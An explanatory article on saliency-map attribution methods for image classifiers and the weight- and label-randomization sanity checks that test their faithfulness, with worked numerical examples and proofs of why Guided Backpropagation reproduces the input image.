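# Faithfulness and plausibility of model explanations after the saliency-map sanity checks

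## Saliency maps and how they were judged before 2017

A saliency map is meant to show which pixels in a picture mattered to an image classifier's answer. It gives every pixel a score and displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture. A procedure that assigns these scores is called an attribution method. Researchers regularly published new attribution methods from 2013 onward, often with practical uses in mind. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a doctor who receives a network's prediction from a medical image and wants to see which part of the image led to it.

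Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, whether or not it is faithful. For several years researchers tended to judge the two together, largely by looking at the maps. This became hard to defend after experiments such as those in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which showed that scrambling a model's weights hardly changed some maps.

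### The classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts an input into one of a fixed list of classes, such as "tiger cat" or "boxer". The classifiers here are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights.

In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid, or filter, that slides across the picture. At each position the layer records the weighted sum of the pixels underneath, producing a grid of numbers called a feature map. A ReLU usually follows, which is the function max(z, 0). It keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Many networks also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, and a final step turns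 the logits into probabilities. Most saliency methods explain the logit. The probability is a less direct target, since it can rise for "cat" merely because the logit for "dog" has fallen.

S(x) is the logit of the class of interest for an image x with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The gradient ∂S/∂x gives, for each pixel, the rate at which S changes when that pixel changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these rates in a single pass from the output back to the input.

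### The methods

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to rank pixels by their influence on that score. They reasoned from the linear case, S(x) = w·x + b, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights. Their map takes the absolute value |∂S/∂xᵢ| and, for a colour image, keeps the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

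Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the score S with respect to that pixel, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. It is meant to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the score, whereas the gradient alone estimates how a small change to the pixel would affect the score.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, measures contributions against a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of any signal, often a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and accumulates the slopes on the way:

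IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness.

The function f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ illustrates how the three methods compare. At x = (1, 2), its output is 3 − 2 = 1. The gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. Gradient times input is (3 × 1, −1 × 2) = (3, −2). For Integrated Gradients with the baseline (0, 0), the slopes are constant along the path, so their integrals are 3 and −1. Multiplying these by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 2, gives (3, −2) again. The scores 3 and −2 sum to the output, 1. The gradient's entries sum to 2 and need not match the output, because they are slopes, not shares of it.

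The methods can give different attributions when a function includes a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues use the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The slope at x = 2 is zero, so both the gradient and gradient times input assign x an attribution of zero, even though x alone changed the output. Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½ and Integrated Gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output.

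DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), addresses the same problem by using differences instead of gradients. The user picks a reference input, and the method passes the difference between actual and reference activations back through the network, so a signal gets through even where the gradient is zero. If Δxᵢ is the difference in an input and ΔS is the difference in the output, the contributions C satisfy Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, ΔS) = ΔS, which is the same property as completeness.

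Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is older. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to split a classifier's output into contributions from single pixels. It starts with the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hands it down layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In its basic form, neuron j shares its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons i that feed it in proportion to zᵢⱼ, the activation of i times the connecting weight:

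Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε · sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) ] × Rⱼ

The small number ε keeps the denominator away from zero, but a little of the total relevance is lost. In the two-input example, the terms z are 3 and −2, their sum is 1 and the relevance to distribute is 1, so LRP with ε = 0 also returns (3, −2). The agreement extends beyond linear functions. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that, in ReLU networks without additive bias terms and with a zero baseline, this form of LRP and one version of DeepLIFT both equal gradient times input. Much of the apparent variety among methods is therefore in how they are derived rather than in what they compute.

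Another family of methods grew out of attempts to visualize what a network's inner units respond to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built the DeconvNet to show which input pattern activated a chosen unit. It sets every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and runs the network backwards. At each step, it undoes the pooling by putting each value back where the maximum was, applies a ReLU to the signal, and filters the result with flipped copies of the layer's filters. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches the gradient computation except at the ReLU.

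Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had trained a network without pooling, where the DeconvNet has no recorded positions to use and gave poor pictures for the higher layers. Their remedy, Guided Backpropagation, combines the two ReLU rules. Let z be the value that entered a ReLU on the forward pass and R the signal that reaches it on the backward pass, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The gradient passes on R · 1[z > 0], the DeconvNet R · 1[R > 0], and Guided Backpropagation R · 1[z > 0] · 1[R > 0]. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

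| z (forward) | R (backward) | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues noted that neither the DeconvNet nor their own method computes a true gradient. Both discard negative signals during the backward pass, so neither can show what counted against a class, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*.

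Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in order to show which region supports a particular class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the logit over the Z positions of each map to get a weight αₖ, and add the maps up:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j),  map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Grad-CAM's ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The resulting map is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the paper's networks. Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by enlarging this map to the size of the picture and multiplying it pixel by pixel with the Guided Backpropagation map.

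SmoothGrad is meant to remove visual noise from the maps that any of these methods produce. It makes N copies of the input x, adds random noise gₙ to each, and averages the resulting maps E: (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ).

### How researchers judged the maps

Before 2017, researchers judged saliency maps mostly by looking at them. Springenberg and colleagues argued for Guided Backpropagation by printing its maps next to the DeconvNet's and pointing to a "striking difference in image quality". *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that averaging improves the visual coherence of maps from other methods. But sharpness is a property of the map alone, so a method that never uses the classifier can still produce a sharp map. An edge detector, for example, marks abrupt changes in a photograph without using any weights or training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output with saliency maps for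 an ImageNet classifier and found a strong resemblance, closest for Guided Backpropagation and its variants.

Selvaraju and colleagues had earlier found that Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph containing both. They then showed 43 online workers maps of two-object pictures and asked them to name the object each map was meant to explain. The workers were right 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, 53% with the DeconvNet and 61% with Guided Grad-CAM. Guessing between two options would give about 50%. The team remarked that Guided Backpropagation's maps were more pleasing to look at than the DeconvNet's, even though the workers did better with the DeconvNet.

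Researchers also checked whether the map highlighted the object. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest gradients to lie on it. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, praised a heatmap of a handwritten 3 for matching human intuition because it marked the horizontal bar and the gap on the left, which together distinguish a 3 from other digits. But the object is already in the picture, so a method that copies the picture's structure will highlight it whatever the model does. Gradient times input partly does this because it multiplies each gradient by the input value. If a third input with value 0 were added to the worked example, its score would be 0 for any weight. An image of a white digit on black consists mostly of such zeros, so the map has to take the shape of the digit even if the weights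 are random.

Judging a map by how well it matches the object can also count against a faithful map, because some classifiers use the background. Sundararajan and colleagues show a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf underneath. In the Grad-CAM paper's most persuasive example, heatmaps for a doctor-or-nurse classifier unexpectedly highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. The evidence for the map came from this repair rather than from its appearance, since a plausible-looking heatmap would have highlighted the stethoscope.

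Localization scores measured how well a map matched the object's location. The ImageNet localization challenge requires a box around the object as well as its label, and Simonyan and colleagues entered it with boxes derived from gradient maps. They presented this more as a use for the maps than as a test of them. Their top-5 error, which allows five guesses per picture, was 46.4%. The winner, which had trained on more than image labels, had an error of 29.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues later ranked explanation methods on the same kind of task. With a single guess, on one standard network, Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5% and the gradient had 61.1%.

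These figures measure how closely one box matches another, and the classifier's only role in the measurement is to supply the class label. Given the right label, a program that picks out the main object in any photograph by colour and contrast would score well as an explanation of any network, trained or not. Part of the gradient's score came from such a program, because Simonyan and colleagues used the map only to pick out likely foreground and background pixels, then traced the object with a colour segmentation algorithm.

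Of the early tests, only the removal tests measured how the model's output changed when parts of the image were hidden or altered. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face but left the ball in the picture visible, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the classifier predicted "tennis ball". Samek and colleagues generalised the test by ranking regions by heatmap score, disturbing them in that order, and measuring how fast the class score fell. On three large image collections, LRP did better than the gradient and the DeconvNet. Selvaraju and colleagues used grey-square maps as a reference for faithfulness. Averaged over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with these maps was 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation and 0.254 for Grad-CAM, which is higher but still weak.

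Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted removal tests too. An image with scrambled pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output score may fall for that reason alone. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test that separated the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to receive a non-zero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Another, implementation invariance, requires identical attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. The gradient violates sensitivity, as the flat ReLU example shows, and DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance.

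Integrated Gradients is the only method in its class that satisfies completeness and a few further axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is zero and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while a method that averages over the orders in which the features can be switched on gives each feature half. They themselves call a preference for either method "somewhat subjective".

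Viewers also cannot tell from a heatmap whether the scores satisfy completeness. This property relates the sum of the scores to the model's output, but software rescales the scores before drawing the heatmap, so the viewer sees only their pattern.

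## Experiments that randomize a model's weights or its training labels

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. In the weight randomization test, they replace some or all of a trained network's weights with random numbers. In the label randomization test, they train a second copy of the network on shuffled labels. They then compare the original and randomized networks' maps for the same images in both tests.

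The tests rest on an argument about invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave an attribution method's maps the same. Every method has some, and many are harmless. For example, reordering the neurons inside a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's function, so the map should not change either. An invariance disqualifies a method only when it conflicts with the task. An engineer who wants to know why a network misclassifies certain images is looking for a fault in what it learned, so a map that stays the same whatever the weights are cannot help her, though it might still be useful for a different question.

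Passing these tests proves much less than failing them. A program could pass by using the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printing the resulting noise as a heatmap. The heatmap would change completely whenever the weights changed, but it would explain nothing about the network. A referee for NIPS 2018, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, similarly wrote in a report posted online that the tests can expose bad explanations but cannot pick out good ones.

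The weight test first appeared in a shorter workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compared maps from trained and randomized networks on 200 test pictures per dataset. It concluded that, for the tested methods as a group, the two sets of maps were similar both to the eye and by a rank correlation. Within months, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) objected in a response, *A Note about*, that the result for Integrated Gradients depended on discarding the signs of the scores. The full paper therefore reports results with and without signs, adds the label test, and reaches different verdicts for different methods. The plain gradient, which the workshop paper had criticized along with the other methods, passes.

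### Randomizing the weights

The gradient of a linear function consists of its weights, so any change to the weights changes the explanation. In a deep network, too many steps separate the weights from the saliency map to determine by inspection how the map depends on them, so this has to be tested by experiment.

The weight test on photographs used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. Adebayo's team divided it into 17 blocks and randomized them cumulatively, starting with the layer that produces the logits and moving down towards the input. At each step they drew new values for all the block's trainable parameters and recomputed the maps. They call this cascading randomization. After the first step, the network can no longer classify anything, because the logits are arbitrary mixtures of the features below them. A map meant to show why the network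 predicted "junco" should therefore change early.

A cascade cannot show how much a saliency map depends on any one layer, because by the time it reaches the lower layers, all the layers above them are random too. The team therefore ran a second version that randomized only one layer and kept the others at their trained values.

They repeated the tests on two much smaller networks, a convolutional network and a multi-layer perceptron, which connects each neuron to every neuron in the previous layer. They trained both networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, which has small grayscale pictures of clothing in the same format. On the digits, the trained convolutional network was right 99.2% of the time and the perceptron 98.7%. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

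### Measuring how alike two maps are

The team looked at the maps and computed four measures of similarity. They drew each map twice, after rescaling its scores to the range from −1 to 1. One version showed only the absolute size of each score, and the other used different colours for positive and negative scores.

Two of the measures are versions of the Spearman rank correlation. It ranks the pixels of each map by score and asks whether the two rankings agree. When no scores are tied, the formula is

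ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, so a pixel that counts heavily against the class comes last. The absolute version first drops the signs, which moves that pixel to the top, next to the pixels that count heavily in favour.

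The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares two maps a and b inside a small window that slides over both. In each window it computes

SSIM = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is a map's average value in the window, σ² is its variance, σₐ_b is the covariance of the two maps, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The formula uses the averages to compare brightness, and the variances and covariance to compare contrast and pattern. The final score is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical maps.

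The fourth measure correlates histograms of gradients, which here means changes in brightness across the map, not the network's gradient. The software divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. This measure responds mostly to outlines. The team used it and SSIM only on the ImageNet maps because both suit natural photographs better than digits on a black background.

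To find out what counts as a low similarity score, the researchers compared gradient maps of 50 ImageNet pictures with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero, so a clearly positive score means that two maps share some structure. The researchers did not set a threshold for how much similarity is too much, and they acknowledged that measuring how similar two pictures look to people is an open research problem.

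### The verdicts on each method

The gradient passed, since its maps changed substantially as the team randomized the network. They found the same for Grad-CAM, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 conflict with that finding, as they were at the top of the range with those of the methods that failed. The SSIM formula may explain this. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, and its final ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so many windows are almost flat in the maps from both before and after randomization. In such a window, the formula's small constants dominate and the score is close to 1, whatever happens elsewhere in the picture. This would make the high score an artefact, but Grad-CAM's pass would then depend on the other evidence.

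Guided Backpropagation clearly failed the randomization tests. Its maps showed no change in any network or dataset, however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and they stayed almost the same when any single layer was randomized. The researchers also tested an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays. Guided Backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps for the trained network and one with entirely random weights. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that the method partly reconstructs the input image.

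"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that Guided Grad-CAM also fails the test, but this finding is less secure. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, which does change when the weights are randomized. The fine detail should remain, since it comes from Guided Backpropagation, but where it appears in the picture should shift. The first NIPS referee noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the submitted manuscript looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation maps beside them. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner a weight of zero, yet that corner was not blank in the Guided Grad-CAM map. The referee concluded that the maps appeared to be incorrect. The published version still reports that Guided Grad-CAM does not change at all, which is hard to reconcile with how the method works.

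Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco, the bird's outline is still visible in their maps after the team randomized several blocks. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and the histogram measure also stay high. The signed rank correlation, however, drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random. On Inception v3, the signed curves of these two methods coincide with the curve of the plain gradient, which passed. The three methods differ in the size of their scores, which is what most heatmaps show.

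Chaszczewicz (2023) writes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that only two of the tested methods fully passed both tests and that the rest gave visually similar results whatever the state of the network. The paper adds that, for some methods, certain metrics detected a difference between the intact and scrambled networks even though the maps looked similar. Signed correlation does this for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input.

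### Why the picture survives and the signs do not

Gradient times input is a product of two factors. Randomizing the network scrambles the gradient, but the input stays the same. A small example shows how this keeps one correlation high while the other collapses. Suppose that a picture has five pixels, three black and two brighter, x = (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1). Let two random vectors u and v stand for the gradients of two unrelated networks:

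| Pixel | x | u | v | x · u | x · v | Rank by absolute value (both products) | Signed rank of x · u | Signed rank of x · v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 0.45 | −0.5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | −0.7 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Ranks run from the smallest value to the largest, and tied pixels share their average rank. Taking absolute values makes the two products rank the pixels identically, so their correlation is 1. If the signs are kept, pixels 4 and 5 swap the lowest and highest ranks, and the correlation is −1.

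The perfect agreement is partly luck, but the correlation would have been high anyway. The three black pixels score zero for any gradient, so they always tie for last when pixels are ranked by absolute score. Only the order of the other two pixels can vary. If the two networks disagree about that order, the correlation is still 7/8, or 0.875, the lowest value possible for gradients without zeros or ties.

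The signed correlation has no such floor. It averages zero over many random draws if positive and negative gradients are equally likely, because each v is then as likely as −v. Replacing v with −v reverses the second ranking and changes the correlation from ρ to −ρ, so the positive and negative values cancel.

For either network, a heatmap of absolute values would therefore show three dark pixels, a moderately bright one and a brighter one, much like x. Adebayo and colleagues ran the same experiment on ImageNet photographs. They multiplied each photograph by two random vectors and found that the input dominated the product even when the vectors changed drastically. Integrated Gradients has the same form when the baseline is black, because it multiplies an averaged gradient by the image.

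Sundararajan and Taly point out that MNIST exaggerates the effect because nearly 80% of a typical digit image is black, though they still found a correlation of about 0.42 between random products after excluding the black pixels. One of the conference referees thought the problem was treating zero as special at all. In a picture of a digit, black means there is no stroke, but in a photograph a black pixel is no less informative than a grey or white one.

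Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the weights, which affect both the signs of its scores and their total. Whether it passes the test depends on how the scores are shown. Signed scores can reveal that a pixel has switched from supporting the class to opposing it, but an absolute-value heatmap of the bird looks much the same before and after the weights are randomized. Showing the signs in colour helps, but Adebayo's team still considered the shape of the input so prominent in the coloured maps that it could mislead an analyst.

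### Randomizing the labels

Unlike a network with random weights, the network in the label randomization test has been trained, but on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The team trained it until its answers matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which large networks can achieve by memorizing the label for each picture. On new pictures, such a network can only guess. The team then compared its saliency maps for test pictures with those of a network trained on the true labels.

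Adebayo and colleagues explain the purpose of randomizing labels with a medical example. If someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrained the network and got the same explanations as before, those explanations cannot have been about the relationship between a scan and its diagnosis.

The team ran this test on the two smaller networks, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The results broadly followed those of the weight test. Gradient maps changed substantially, with or without SmoothGrad's averaging, and the highlighted areas in the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. This time the Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly. But for a picture of a 0, the method still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so the map looked like a sensible explanation even though the network could only guess. In the maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, many signs flipped,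 but the digit remained easy to recognize.

The label test is weaker evidence than the weight test. The third referee for NIPS doubted that a faithful map has to change when the labels do. A network that memorizes pictures still needs features to tell them apart, and the strokes that distinguish a 0 from a 7 may also do this. If the networks trained on true and random labels rely on the same strokes, an accurate method should highlight them in both cases. The referee agreed that one would hope to see some difference and recommended the paper, but after reading the team's response still found that it lacked a thorough discussion of the label test. This problem is smaller with random weights because the two networks no longer share learned features, though they still share an architecture.

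### Edge detectors and visual judgement

An edge detector fails these tests completely because it uses neither the model's weights nor its training labels, so randomizing them cannot change its output. Adebayo and colleagues warn about judging explanations by eye because several kinds of saliency map resemble that output. An object's edges tend to include the features a viewer already believes are important. A person who sees a highlighted beak may take it as the network's reason for answering "bird", even though the beak is highlighted only because it has a sharp outline. The paper calls this a risk of confirmation bias.

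The team also erased everything in a photograph except its edges and computed saliency maps for what remained. With Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, these maps looked much like the maps of the full photograph. The team suggests that some saliency methods may amount to image processing, such as edge detection or noise removal, carried out through a classifier.

To see where the edges could come from, the team analysed a network with one convolutional layer. It slides a single 3 by 3 filter w over the picture x, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights that connect the pixel to positions where the ReLU is on:

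∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

Here k and l run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. The picture's brightness affects the formula only through a.

A single row of pixels illustrates this. The row steps from dark to bright: …, 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, …. An arbitrary filter applies the weights (0.5, −1, 0.8) to the left neighbour, the pixel itself and the right neighbour. It gives 0.5 − 1 + 0.8 = 0.3 within the dark stretch, 0.9 within the bright stretch, and 0.5 − 1 + 2.4 = 1.9 at the last dark pixel. At the first bright pixel it gives 0.5 − 3 + 2.4 = −0.1, so the ReLU switches off only there. Away from the step, each pixel's gradient is the full sum of the weights, 0.3. The three pixels that feed the switched-off position each lose one weight from their sum, so the map is flat except at the step: …, 0.3, 0.3, −0.2, 1.3, −0.5, 0.3, …. Another random filter would give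 other numbers, and some filters would miss the step altogether, but as long as all brightness values are positive, the map can depart from its constant value only near an edge.

The paper suggests only that "perhaps" something similar happens in networks with many layers. Its referees were not fully persuaded, with good reason. One called the analysis of the convolutional layer hand-wavy. Another pointed out that a network with one convolutional layer and pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a map full of edges could be an accurate description of it. The paper's own results also pose a difficulty, because the plain gradient picks out edges in the one-layer network too, yet it passes the weight test in the deep networks. The one-layer analysis therefore shows how a random network can produce a plausible map, but something else must explain why Guided Backpropagation keeps producing the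 same map.

As a referee observed, classifiers use edges and shapes, so a faithful saliency map will often contain them. The comparison with an edge detector shows that a viewer cannot tell from the map whether the edges matter to the network, so the case against a particular method has to come from the randomization tests.

### What a failure leaves open

Adebayo and colleagues present their work as a step towards stricter evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods". They also point out that a failed method may still describe the network's architecture. Randomizing the weights does not change the number of layers, the size of the filters or the way the filters slide over the picture, and these have a large influence by themselves. Adebayo and colleagues had mentioned in the workshop paper that a simple classifier trained on the features of a random convolutional network can read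 MNIST digits with an error of about 2%. Other researchers have used untrained networks to remove noise from a picture or fill in its missing parts.

A map that doesn't depend on the weights could therefore still help show what an architecture tends to pick up. The team would accept using it only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough, and not for finding out what a network learned from its data. In the workshop paper, they had guessed that the maps mostly reflect the network's lower layers, which respond to simple features such as edges even when their weights are random.

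Researchers still use the weight test, though not always as cautiously. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the cascading version to HiT, an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributes. The maps changed a great deal after randomization, and the paper takes this as a sign that they highlight the regions the model uses. Passing the test can't establish that, since Binder (2022) found that maps made of random noise also do well in cascading tests. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) also argue that the choice of classification tasks confounds the original failures.

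The verdicts also may not carry over from one kind of network to another. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects as well as name them. In the weight test, they combined three detectors with Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each, and inspected maps for 15 pictures. They scored each combination on visual criteria, such as whether the randomized network's map still looked like an edge detector's, with higher scores for greater sensitivity to the weights. The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, while on Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 and Guided Backpropagation only 1.

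These scores are the researchers' own visual judgments of a small sample, and the paper is inconsistent about what they mean. According to its results section, every method passes the weight test, but according to its conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. The researchers ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained on images of marine debris. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that on EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation works like the plain gradient, and its maps turn into noise when the weights are random. This is because the method differs from the plain gradient only in how it handles ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none.

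## Proofs of why some methods ignore the weights

A proof explains much of Guided Backpropagation's failure in the weight test. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a simple network with random weights, the method approximately returns the input picture regardless of the class it is meant to explain. Later proofs cover other methods that alter the backward pass, as well as methods that do respond to the weights.

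### Why Guided Backpropagation returns the picture

The network in the proof has three layers: the input, a convolutional layer followed by a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. The convolutional layer has N filters, w₁ to w_N. Each filter looks at small overlapping patches of the picture, y₁, y₂ and so on, and a patch contains p numbers. The logit of class k is

Sₖ(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼₖ · max(wᵢ · yⱼ, 0)

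where Vᵢⱼₖ is the top-layer weight that connects filter i at patch j to class k. Every entry of w and V is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation c.

Running this network backwards gives each patch a weighted sum of the filters that responded to it:

Σᵢ Vᵢⱼₖ · 1[wᵢ · yⱼ > 0] · wᵢ

The gradient map is the result of placing these sums back where the patches came from and adding them where patches overlap. In this network, Guided Backpropagation changes only the backward ReLU, which replaces Vᵢⱼₖ with max(Vᵢⱼₖ, 0), so filters with a negative top-layer weight drop out.

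In the plain gradient, the top-layer weights are as often negative as positive, so the filter terms tend to cancel. Once the negative weights are gone, the remaining terms add up. What they add up to depends on the forward ReLU, which has already removed every filter that did not respond to the patch. Random filters point in all directions equally often, and the ones that respond are those on the patch's side. For every filter that leans away from the patch in one direction, another is equally likely to lean the opposite way, so the sideways parts average out and only the part along the patch remains:

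average of the responding wᵢ = √(2/π) · c · yⱼ / ‖yⱼ‖

Here ‖yⱼ‖ is the length of the patch as a vector. The sum therefore points along the patch itself.

Some made-up numbers show both effects. A patch consists of a dark pixel and a bright one, y = (0, 1), and four filters respond to it:

| Filter | Top weight, class A | Top weight, class B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 |
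| (2, 1) | −2 | 1 |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| **Gradient** | (−2, −1) | (1, −1) |
| **Guided Backpropagation** | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The gradients for the two classes differ, and neither resembles the patch. Guided Backpropagation gives twice the patch for both classes, even though it uses different filters for each. In this example, the parts of the filters that don't lie along the patch cancel exactly. With random filters they cancel only approximately, but the approximation improves as the number of filters, N, increases, because the part along the patch grows in proportion to N and the random remainder only to √N.

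To go from patches to the whole picture, Nie and colleagues also assume that all patches have about the same length. The formula divides each patch by its length, so where lengths differ, dim areas come out relatively brighter than in the original, though the picture would still be easy to recognize.

An error of ε requires at most on the order of p/ε² filters, ignoring smaller factors. A 3 by 3 filter on a colour picture has p = 27, so an error of 0.1 requires at most on the order of a thousand filters. In practice, far fewer are enough for a recognizable map. The team's random network produced a clear picture of a tabby cat with 256 filters, even though these were larger (7 by 7).

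Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes the whole image as input rather than a small patch, so p is the number of values in the image, about 150,000 for a standard ImageNet input. As expected, Guided Backpropagation gave noise on a fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons. Even with the image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and the number of neurons raised to 70,000, the map was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters. The clean maps therefore depend on both the small filters of convolutional networks and the backward ReLU.

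For the plain gradient, the same calculation gives random noise. This is reasonable for a network that has learned nothing, and it is consistent with the gradient passing the weight test.

The calculation also explains why even the plain gradient traces edges in the one-layer network that Adebayo and colleagues analysed. That network sums its ReLU outputs, so every top-layer weight is effectively 1. Since there are no negative weights for a backward ReLU to remove, the gradient and Guided Backpropagation are the same, and the cancellation that turns the gradient into noise in other networks cannot happen. The edges stay visible because the network has only one filter, so nothing averages out across filters. With many random filters, the map would approach the image itself.

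The DeconvNet has the backward ReLU but no forward one, so it averages over all filters, including those that did not respond. This average is zero, so the map is noise. With max-pooling, the DeconvNet sends its signal back to the largest value in each neighbourhood, which usually comes from a position where the filter responded. Pooling therefore roughly replaces the missing forward ReLU. When Nie's team added a pooling layer to the random network, the DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognizable image of a cat. The recovery stays imperfect with any number of filters, because pooling sometimes discards a position where the filter responded or keeps one where it did not. The team suggests that this may cause the odd textures in DeconvNet maps.

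### What carries over to trained networks

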